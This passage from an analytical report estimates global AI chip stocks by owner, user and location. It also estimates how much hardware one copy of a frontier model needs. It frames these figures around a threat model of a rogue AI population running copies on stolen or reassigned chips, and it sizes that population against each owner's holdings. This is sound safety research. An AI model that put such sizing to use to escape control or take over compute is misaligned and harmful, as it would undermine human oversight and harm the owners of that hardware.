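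Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom's deliveries of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in total computing power between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. The third quarter ended around the start of August. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the gain came from a shift to more powerful models. Google received almost as many TPUs, about 780,000, in the third calendar quarter of 2025, but those averaged the computing power of one Nvidia H100 each, compared with 2.5 for the newer ones.

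### Outside estimates

Few organisations outside Epoch AI publish directly comparable estimates, and most of those estimates are in dollars. *Narrative* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, puts the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The chips in Epoch AI's table for that quarter cost about $51 billion. The 13% gap isn't concerning, because TechInsights has a wider scope, which seems to include some ordinary processors for AI servers. The comparison supports the dollar total in Epoch AI's model, but it can't be used to check the later conversions from dollars to chips and from chips to H100e.

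In January 2026, TechInsights forecast that the AI chip market would grow from $220 billion in 2025 to more than $500 billion in 2028, or about 2.3 times in three years. That already looks too low, because Nvidia's data center revenue grew by almost the same factor in the year to July 2026.

For Google's chips, by contrast, Epoch AI's figures show less growth than TrendForce expected. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* predicted that Google's TPU shipments would grow by more than 40% in 2026. Epoch AI's figures show almost no growth in the number of chips between mid-2025 and mid-2026, though strong shipments late in 2026 could still bring the year's total up to TrendForce's forecast. Epoch AI counts only the TPUs that come through Broadcom, and TrendForce mentions a second supplier, MediaTek. If MediaTek is already delivering TPUs in large numbers, the world's stock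 is somewhat larger than Epoch AI's total.

### The *AI 2027* projection

In 2025, Dean projected a stock of 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, several times what existed when the forecast came out. Deliveries have been faster than projected. The delivered total was about 32 million H100e in mid-2026, when quarterly sales were around 9 million, so it would have passed 40 million in about September. If sales keep to their trend, it will be 50 million or slightly more by the end of December.

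The projection is more accurate as a forecast of chips in service. Close to 40 million chips will be in service at the end of 2026 if each takes three months to start running, or about 32 million if each takes six. Forty million is therefore a reasonable round figure for the chips that copies of a rogue AI could be running on at that point, but it is about a fifth too low for all the chips that will exist.

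## Who owns, uses and hosts the chips

At a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. Those chips are part of Oracle's share if chips are counted by owner, OpenAI's if they are counted by user, and the United States' if they are counted by location. People who cite a company's or country's share of the world's chips often don't say which count they mean, and the results can differ by a factor of two or more.

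### The owners

Five US companies own most of the stock: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers for the size of their data centers. Together they held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100e. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

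Google leads because it designs its own chips. Its TPUs came to about 3.7 million H100e, and its Nvidia chips added another 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that Nvidia supplied most of the computing power at the other four.

In the same database, Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the stock. They had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to Epoch AI figures that the New York Times published and Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reproduced. Their holdings grew almost fivefold in two years, but the total stock grew faster, so their share fell from somewhere between 10% and 15% in early 2024.

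Epoch AI defines ownership loosely. It assigns a chip to the company that controls it, even if outside investors paid for part of the data center, and rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hardly appear among the owners, because they rent nearly all the chips they use.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Some chips are easy to assign to owners. Until the end of 2025, Google kept its TPUs to use or rent out, and Amazon did the same with its Trainium chips. Huawei sells its chips almost entirely within China, so Epoch AI assigns them to Chinese companies as a group.

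Nvidia's chips are harder. Nvidia has many customers, often sells through companies that assemble servers, and rarely says who bought what. It does tell investors how much revenue comes from broad groups of customers. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta, which doesn't run a cloud business. Epoch AI then divides the revenue among the companies as follows:

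1. It starts from analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, for example, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, against 224,000 for Meta.
2. It converts shares of total revenue into shares of data center revenue, which made up about 88% of the total in 2024. Microsoft's 19% becomes roughly 21%.
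3. It compares the results with what each company spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have shrunk as a part of Meta's spending just as Meta was pouring money into AI. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%.
4. It allows for discounts, since hyperscalers pay an estimated 5–10% less for servers than smaller clouds do.

The last step uses a short formula. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, a dollar of their spending buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

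(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at one half and d at 10%, the factor is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

For 2025, this process attributes 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. The combined share is more certain than the individual ones, because Nvidia's own statements limit the error in the total and there is no comparable evidence for the split. Oracle's share has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI checked it against Oracle's Abilene campus, which had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025. That would be around half of Oracle's estimated purchases in the first nine months of the year, which is plausible for its largest site.

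The hyperscalers' share may not have kept rising in 2026. Nvidia said that in the quarter ending in January, the top five, this time including Meta, accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue, and that other customers were growing faster. Google's control of TPUs is also weakening. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs for itself, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has spoken of one gigawatt of them for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 chips, which at 2.3 H100e each would come to 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

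xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX has since acquired, is another owner on the rise. It had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 in its two Colossus data centers near Memphis. By September 2026 the two sites held around 1.4 million, Epoch AI estimates, which is roughly 4% of all the chips that makers had delivered by the middle of the year.

### Smaller clouds and everyone else

CoreWeave is the largest of the smaller clouds, companies that rent out AI chips but are not hyperscalers. It is also the best documented, because it reports its power capacity every quarter. At the end of 2024 it had 250,000 chips drawing 360 megawatts. A year later it had 850 megawatts. Epoch AI used the power needs of newer chips to estimate how much computing power CoreWeave had added, and put its total at 781,000 H100e in service, or about 852,000 including chips it had bought but not yet installed. Two checks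 support the estimate. Renting out the chips at typical prices would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. CoreWeave would have had 734,000 H100e in service if it got as much computing power from each megawatt as the Abilene campus does.

No such evidence exists for most of the remaining owners, which Epoch AI groups as "Other". This group holds roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, or about 3 million H100e. Epoch AI expects it to include dozens of smaller clouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, companies that buy chips for their own use, national projects, and scientific laboratories. Only a few have published figures. Tesla, for instance, told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

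The 3 million is what remains of the estimated total after subtracting the chips of owners that Epoch AI can identify, so any error in the larger estimates also affects it. If the hyperscalers owned 68% of the stock instead of 71%, the "Other" group would have 600,000 more H100e, an increase of a fifth.

Epoch AI thinks smaller clouds may own most of this remainder. That is hard to reconcile with an outside estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that CoreWeave was larger than the next 15 such companies in the US and Europe combined. If the estimate is right, those 15 had less than 0.85 million H100e between them. More than 2 million must then belong to clouds in Asia, still smaller companies or other kinds of owners, though some of this may not exist if the world total is too high. Public data identify no owner for more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

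### Governments

Epoch AI's ownership data does not list governments separately. The US national laboratories fall under "Other". The "China" category covers companies based in China, and the data does not separate state-owned firms from private ones.

A rough calculation suggests an upper limit on the share of AI chips owned by governments outside China. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that build a country's own AI capacity, mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. If those customers bought the usual mix of chips, they received about 1.2 million H100e that year, or 6% of the world's stock. Governments promote these projects, but companies own most of them, so the governments' own share must be much smaller.

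The other calculation starts from the 3 million H100e in the "Other" group. If smaller clouds own more than half of that, governments, universities and companies outside the cloud business together own less than 1.5 million, or about 7% of the stock. Secret military systems would not change this estimate much, because Nvidia's revenue would still include their chips.

Governments outside China probably own at most a few percent of the stock, and possibly less than 1%. Consistent with this, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that traditional supercomputing powers such as the UK, Germany and Japan play only marginal roles in its dataset, which it attributes to the dominance of large US companies. Governments can also rent chips, so they may use more than they own.

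### The users

Who uses the chips matters more than who owns them when comparing a rogue AI with lawful AI developers. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the five developers that it believes had the most at the end of 2025. The table's last column shows each estimate as a share of 16 million H100e, the amount that would have been running if each chip took three months to enter service.

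| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running chips. Epoch AI also concludes, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that they probably had less than half of the world's computing power. Their share depends on how long chips wait to enter service. With a six-month wait, only about 12 million H100e were running, and 6.1 million would be just over half. But a longer wait also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from the chips they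 own. Correcting for this brings the five's share down to about 47%.

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI takes this to mean power for computing equipment alone, without cooling. A simplified version of its conversion to H100e goes like this:

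1. A server needs about 1,275 watts for each Hopper chip in it and 1,833 watts for each Blackwell.
2. Other computing equipment in the data center adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 and 2,090 watts per chip.
3. Nvidia's sales suggest that OpenAI had about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells. A group of that size draws 424 kilowatts.
4. Each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, so the group amounts to 148 + 253 = 401 H100e, or about 945 per megawatt.
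5. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e.

Epoch AI's full model gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI. The model includes some older chips that do less work per watt, and it assigns a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts covers whole buildings with their cooling. If it does, OpenAI had a little over 1 million H100e. That seems unlikely, because a separate estimate based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 comes to 1.64 million.

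Anthropic has not published a figure for its total power capacity, so Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, and its knowledge of Anthropic's data centers was presumably second-hand. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide around 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide close to 980.

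Anthropic's spending fits the memo's figures less well. The company reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, although in the memo it has about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each chip. An Amazon campus in Indiana provides a firmer lower limit on Anthropic's capacity, since it held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic was probably its only major user.

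The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs rest largely on guesses about how their parent companies divide up their chips. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of the 5 million H100e that Google owned were running. Google has said that about half of its machine learning capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the running chips (1.58 million H100e). Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Epoch AI estimates that its AI lab used about half of the chips that were running.

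The chips that the five don't use run recommendation systems, models that anyone can download, and models for images, biology and robotics. Less well-funded developers of language models use some of them too. This mix of uses matters for the argument that lawful users would far outnumber a rogue AI, because a chip that ranks advertisements isn't running a model comparable to the rogue one, though its owner could reassign it.

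### Changes in use during 2026

Anthropic's use has grown quickly. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, about 280,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The Indiana campus added around 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Adding only Colossus 1 and the Indiana expansion to the estimate for the end of 2025 gives about 1.7 million H100e by the middle of 2026, or 7% of the chips then running. The true figure was probably much higher, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion on computing in the second quarter, almost as much as it spent in all of 2025.

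The same deal left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million H100e of its parent company's 1.4 million. Google, which owns more chips than anyone else, has also agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Since each dollar buys more computing power every year, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple. OpenAI would then have more than 5.2 million H100e at the end of 2026, or at least 13% of the roughly 40 million likely to be running by then. It is therefore roughly on course for Dean's projection of 15–20% by the end of 2027.

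Use could become far more concentrated. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together begin with 20% of the world's running chips and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last, because once the two companies used most of the world's chips, they could grow no faster than chip production.

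### Where the chips are

Company data are a poor guide to where chips are, because hyperscalers build data centers in many countries. In October 2026, Epoch AI published location estimates based on customs records instead. The method works because most chips have to cross a border on their way to a data center. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). For chips that China makes itself, Epoch AI uses domestic production data.

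About 72% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The US share is rising, and the report puts it at 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. Those six months account for so much of the total that the implied US share of everything delivered up to the end of 2025 is only about 68%.

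At that point, the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, all US companies, owned about 78% of the stock. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the world's AI computing power belonged to US companies but was located in other countries. Rules that apply to US companies would therefore cover more chips than rules that apply only within the US.

China's 10% by location is nearly twice its share by ownership, probably mainly because of smuggling. The ownership figure covers only official purchases, and Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 more H100e entered China in breach of US export rules by the end of 2025. Adding those to the 1.16 million that Chinese companies bought openly gives 1.82 million, or 9% of the stock at the time. The remaining difference is small enough to come from the later date of the customs data, from chips made by Chinese companies other than Huawei, which the ownership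 data leaves out, or from ordinary error. The smuggled amount could be larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be about 1.4 million H100e at the ratio for OpenAI's chips.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, 何 reports, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Causes include export controls and reliance on less powerful chip models. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

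Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allow. Neither the ownership figure nor the location figure for China includes these chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If the same was true at the end of 2025, the official 1.16 million H100e was a little over half of the total, and Chinese companies were using about 2.2 million H100e, or 11% of the world's stock.

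### Each owner's share of the stock

The table below gives each owner's share of the 20 million H100e that makers had delivered by the end of 2025. The last column compares 100,000 H100e, the size of the example population in earlier sections, with each owner's chips. That amount is 0.5% of the total stock.

| Owner | Share of delivered stock | 100,000 H100e as a share of the owner's chips |
|---|---|---|
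| Google | 25% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 3% |
| Amazon | 12% | 4% |
| Meta | 12% | 4% |
| Chinese companies (official purchases) | 6% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | just under 10% |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 12% |
| xAI | 3% | 18% |
| All others, including governments | about 15% | 3% |

A rogue AI population that needed 100,000 H100e would use a very small share of the world's stock and about one in fifty of Google's chips. It would use about an eighth of the chips owned by CoreWeave, which was probably the world's sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. A company with a hundredth of CoreWeave's holdings would have about 8,500 H100e, so the population would take up all the chips of a dozen companies that size.

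## How much hardware one copy of a frontier model needs

Karnofsky's figures imply that a copy needs a twentieth of an H100, and the forum estimate implies about four H100e. Engineers have since produced better evidence by measuring how many users or agents a machine can serve. When it runs on new chips alongside many other copies, a copy of a trillion-weight open model needs between 0.014 and 0.56 H100e, depending mostly on how much text it takes in. The best closed models probably need several times more. A copy that runs alone still needs a whole machine.

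### Kimi K2.6 on the world's Blackwell chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumed that all of them were in racks of 72, which gives 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 of GB300s.

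Epoch AI considered three kinds of request, with 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input, each followed by 1,000 tokens of output. The shortest is a little longer than the average query on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. Coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input, and long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. Every user gets at least 35 tokens per second, about as fast as GPT-5.5 ran for customers at the time.

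For both prefill and decode, Epoch AI calculates the time needed for arithmetic and the time needed to move data in and out of memory. The chips can do the two jobs at once, so the longer time sets the pace. In prefill, the arithmetic time for B simultaneous requests is

input length × B × (2 × A / F4 + 2 × (k + v) × L × h × n / F8)

The first term covers the weights, and A is the number of weights the model uses for each token. Kimi K2.6 consists largely of separate blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them, so A is 32 billion out of a trillion weights. The factor of 2 is there because each weight used takes one multiplication and one addition.

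The second term covers attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. L is the context length, n is the number of layers, and h is the number of attention heads that work in parallel in each layer. For each token, a head uses a key of size k and a value of size v. F4 and F8 are the rack's speeds in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The formula uses both because Epoch AI assumes 4 bits for the weights and 8 for attention.

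A GB200 rack performs 720 × 10^15 operations per second at 4-bit precision. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input, arithmetic on the weights takes about 0.7 milliseconds, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

The memory time is

(size of the weights + size of the KV caches) / memory bandwidth

The rack spends this time once in prefill and once for each of the 1,000 output tokens in decode. The table gives the results for a GB200 rack and inputs of 8,000 tokens.

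| Stage | Arithmetic time (ms) | Memory time (ms) | Arithmetic and memory time with 100 requests (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B | 100 and 0.95 |
| Decode | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B | 50 and 918 |

Arithmetic limits prefill, and memory limits decode. (The article also gives 0.3 × B for the arithmetic in decode, which would not change this.)

Operators use two techniques to get more out of the hardware. They overlap the stages, using the rack's spare arithmetic capacity to process the next batch's inputs while it reads memory to produce the current batch's answers. They also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Each correct guess saves a pass through the large model. Speculative decoding triples the speed of decode but raises total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because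 it doesn't speed up prefill. With both techniques, a GB200 rack could in theory produce about 610,000 tokens per second.

### Calibration on test runs

Epoch AI compared the uncorrected formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. The formulas overestimated the real speeds by a factor of five on average. The test runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis.

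Epoch AI corrected the formulas by fitting three numbers to the runs: the 65% arithmetic efficiency, the 30% memory efficiency, and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. It could estimate them separately because each has its largest effect under different conditions. For example, the fixed delay matters most in small batches, and arithmetic efficiency matters only where arithmetic is the bottleneck. The memory efficiency is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it also reflects the time chips spend passing data to one another, which the formulas leave out.

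These corrections reduce the estimated output of a GB200 rack by a little over a third, to about 400,000 tokens per second. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest InferenceX runs of these models used systems much smaller than a full rack. The uncorrected formulas were closer to the measurements at high throughput, which suggests that the error for a full rack is well below fivefold.

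### From tokens to copies

The totals in the second column of the next table come from Epoch AI. The other columns are new calculations from those totals, for copies that each produce 35 tokens per second. In these calculations, the 3.4 million chips are equivalent to 8 million H100e, which is 40% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered by the end of 2025.

| Input per request | Output of all the chips (tokens per second) | Copies running | Copies per rack | H100e per copy |
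|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 11,900 | 0.014 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 | 0.047 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 300 | 0.56 |

For the first row, 20 billion divided by 35 is about 570 million copies, and 8 million H100e divided by 570 million copies is 0.014 H100e per copy. Rating each chip at 2.5 H100e instead gives a total of 8.5 million H100e and raises every figure in the last column by 6%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

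When the input grows 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, a copy needs 40 times as much hardware, mainly because of attention. Arithmetic on the weights grows in proportion to the input's length, from 0.7 to about 11 milliseconds per request. Arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length, from about 0.3 to roughly 75 milliseconds.

The estimate of 0.56 H100e for a copy working with 128,000 tokens is probably too high for most agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, so the rack processes 128,000 tokens from scratch for every 1,000 it produces. An agent usually adds only a little text at each step of a long task, and the operator can reuse the KV cache for the rest. The estimate is fair for a copy that keeps taking in long new documents.

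### One copy on the smallest machine

All these averages assume that hundreds or thousands of copies share each rack. The figure is very different for the smallest machine that can run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A standard server has eight H100s, for a total of 640 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which leaves about 140 for KV caches. Each copy's cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens of context, so the server can hold roughly 30 copies.

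Thirty copies is an upper limit, because the server also needs memory for intermediate results. The copies would also be fairly slow. Eight H100s can together read 26.8 terabytes per second. When their memory is full, they must read all 640 gigabytes at each decoding step, which takes 24 milliseconds at the rated speed and about 80 at 30% efficiency. Adding the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds, each copy would generate about 12 tokens per second, and speculative decoding might raise that to 35.

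The limit of 30 also assumes that the copies keep their caches. If each copy repeatedly took in 128,000 new tokens, it would need an average of 0.56 H100e, so eight H100s could support only about 14 copies.

Each copy needs 0.27 H100e when the server runs 30 copies and 0.8 when it runs ten. A single copy occupies all eight chips, which is 14 times the average for inputs of 128,000 tokens and about 570 times the average for inputs of 8,000. The single copy would run fast, because the chips have to read only the experts that each token uses, or about 16 gigabytes of weights instead of 500, but most of the server's capacity would go unused.

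Newer chips lower the minimum somewhat. A GB300 has about 287 gigabytes of memory, so two of them can hold the weights with 75 gigabytes to spare. Two GB300s count as 5 H100e.

MLCommons results for Nvidia's newest racks, reported by Nexithon Technologies, show how much the hardware needed per copy depends on how many copies share a rack. If both tests used the full rack of 72 chips, each copy used about a twentieth of a chip when the rack handled 1,536 requests at once and more than 14 chips when it handled five.

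The number of chips a rogue AI would need therefore depends on both how many copies it runs and how many share each server. A thousand copies would occupy 8,000 H100s if each had its own eight-chip server, but only about 270 if 30 copies shared each server.

### Why an H100e is a poor measure of agents

The GB300 has a 25-fold advantage over the H100 on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which no individual specification accounts for. It has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory. The gap is wider in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 has no special circuits for. A GB300 can perform about 15 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second, roughly 7.5 times as many as an H100 can at 8 bits.

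The rest comes largely from how many chips share one set of weights. Every group of linked chips has to store all the weights before it can hold any copy's cache. Kimi K2.6's weights leave 17.5 gigabytes per chip for caches in a server of eight H100s and 280 gigabytes per chip in a rack of 72 GB300s. Having 16 times as much room per chip allows larger batches.

The difference grows with the size of the model. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 1.28 trillion weights would fill the H100 server and leave no room for caches. The same model would take up about 3% of the GB300 rack's memory.

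According to the index, GB300s can run ten times as many agents per H100e as H100s can (25 divided by 2.5). The averages for Kimi K2.6 come from Blackwell chips, so a rogue AI using H100s would need roughly ten times as many H100e for each copy doing agentic work.

The index also shows that hardware per copy is falling even for an unchanged model. The world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6 times in a year when, by Li's estimate, 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The average H100e could therefore run almost 1.8 times as many agents at the end of that year as at the beginning, so each copy needed more than 40% less hardware.

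### Measurements on coding agents

The best check on these estimates comes from tests that imitate agents at work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million building. The company's staff recorded 393 of their own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark strips out the content and replays the sessions on other models, keeping the original timing and the pattern of repeated text.

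One of those models is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model that has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The median request in its runs had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens.

In one run of DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight B300 chips served 384 agents at once, or 48 per chip. The chips had memory for about 43 million tokens of cache, slightly less than the agents needed, so the average context was at least 112,000 tokens. At 2.53 H100e per chip, each agent used about 0.053 H100e. That is less than a tenth of the 0.56 H100e derived for Kimi K2.6 at a similar context length, even though Kimi K2.6 is a smaller model.

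Cache reuse probably explains most of this. About 92% of the input was already in a cache, so the system had to process only 8% from scratch. The agents also pause while their tools run, which frees the chips for others. They may also have received fewer than 35 tokens per second. Quilici and colleagues warn that some high-throughput setups keep users waiting a long time for the first token.

A second run used eight B200s, which have nearly the same rating in H100e as B300s, and had 196 agents, about half as many. B300s have 50% more memory than B200s, but they had room for almost twice as much cached text (43 million tokens against 22 million) because the model's weights take up the same space on either machine. At 4 bits each, DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up about 800 gigabytes, which leaves roughly 640 gigabytes free on eight B200s and about 1,360 on eight B300s.

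AgentPerf, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, gives a similar result for new chips but a much worse one for old chips. It replays coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support at a required speed. According to Forkast, the easiest level requires 20 tokens per second and a first token within 10 seconds for 95% of requests, and the hardest requires 180 tokens per second. Nvidia published the first results, again with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wccftech reports that the GB300 supports 57.5 agents per chip and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, supports 1.4.

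| Test | Chip | Agents per chip | H100e per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentX | B300 | 48 | 0.053 |
| AgentX | B200 | 24.5 | 0.10 |
| AgentPerf | GB300 | 57.5 | 0.044 |
| AgentPerf | H200 | 1.4 | 0.71 |

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e. An agent on H200s therefore takes 16 times as many H100e as one on GB300s, a larger gap than the index gives. Limited memory is probably part of the reason, since Quilici and colleagues found that it keeps H200s from competing with newer chips on this model at high throughput. Nvidia also had a reason to make its new product look good.

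Another comparison in AgentX gives a smaller gap. On Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, B300s delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as H100s. At Epoch AI's prices of $43,000 for a B300 and $25,000 for an H100, that is about 20 times as much performance per chip and 8 times as much per H100e. The conversion is rough because the AgentX comparison includes running costs as well as purchase prices. It still suggests that the index's factor of ten is about right, at least for a model small enough to fit comfortably on eight H100s.

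Better software can raise output from the same chips. Engineers who used AgentX to tune one serving program changed how it alternated between prefill and decode, and output from DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token also rose, from 36.5 seconds to 59. Forkast also gives a GB300 result of 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, about 50% more than the 61,400 in Wccftech's table. If the chips drew the same power in both tests, the higher figure would correspond to about 0.03 H100e per agent. A reasonable estimate for a large open model on well-run Blackwell chips is therefore 0.03 to 0.1 H100e per agent.

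### Heavier closed models

Kimi K2.6 is no longer close to the frontier. It scored 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Developers of closed models don't publish how many weights their models have, so estimates of model size rely on indirect evidence.

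Quilici and colleagues put the open model Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, "in the same range" as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, and use it as a stand-in for closed models of that size. That would make those models about three times as large as Kimi K2.6. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would nearly fill the 1,440 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight B200s. SemiAnalysis had to spread the model over more than one such server. Running it on H100s would take at least three servers, or 24 chips.

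Prices suggest a similar ratio for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6 in May 2026. Epoch AI guesses that half the price of OpenAI's models is profit, while Kimi's developer charges little more than its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6.

Li and Bye's estimates imply a much larger difference. They estimate that the hardware from three years of chip production could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same hardware running the most capable models nonstop could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running all 168 hours of the week works about 4.2 times as long as an employee with a 40-hour week, so 33 to 167 million agents could supply those hours. Each would need 11 to 57 times as much hardware as an agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an agent on DeepSeek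 V4 Pro needs 0.044 H100e, one on a top model would need 0.5 to 2.5 H100e.

If the top models have about 3 trillion weights, their size can't explain that gap. They might use a larger fraction of their weights for each token, or Li and Bye might have assumed faster agents. Without more detail from the developers, a reasonable estimate is that one copy of a top model needs 5 to 10 times as much hardware as Kimi K2.6, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

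| Measure | Kimi K2.6 | 5 times heavier | 10 times heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per copy, 8,000 tokens of input | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| H100e per copy, 25,000 tokens | 0.047 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| H100e per copy, 128,000 tokens | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Fewest H100s that hold the weights, in servers of eight | 8 | 32 | 64 |

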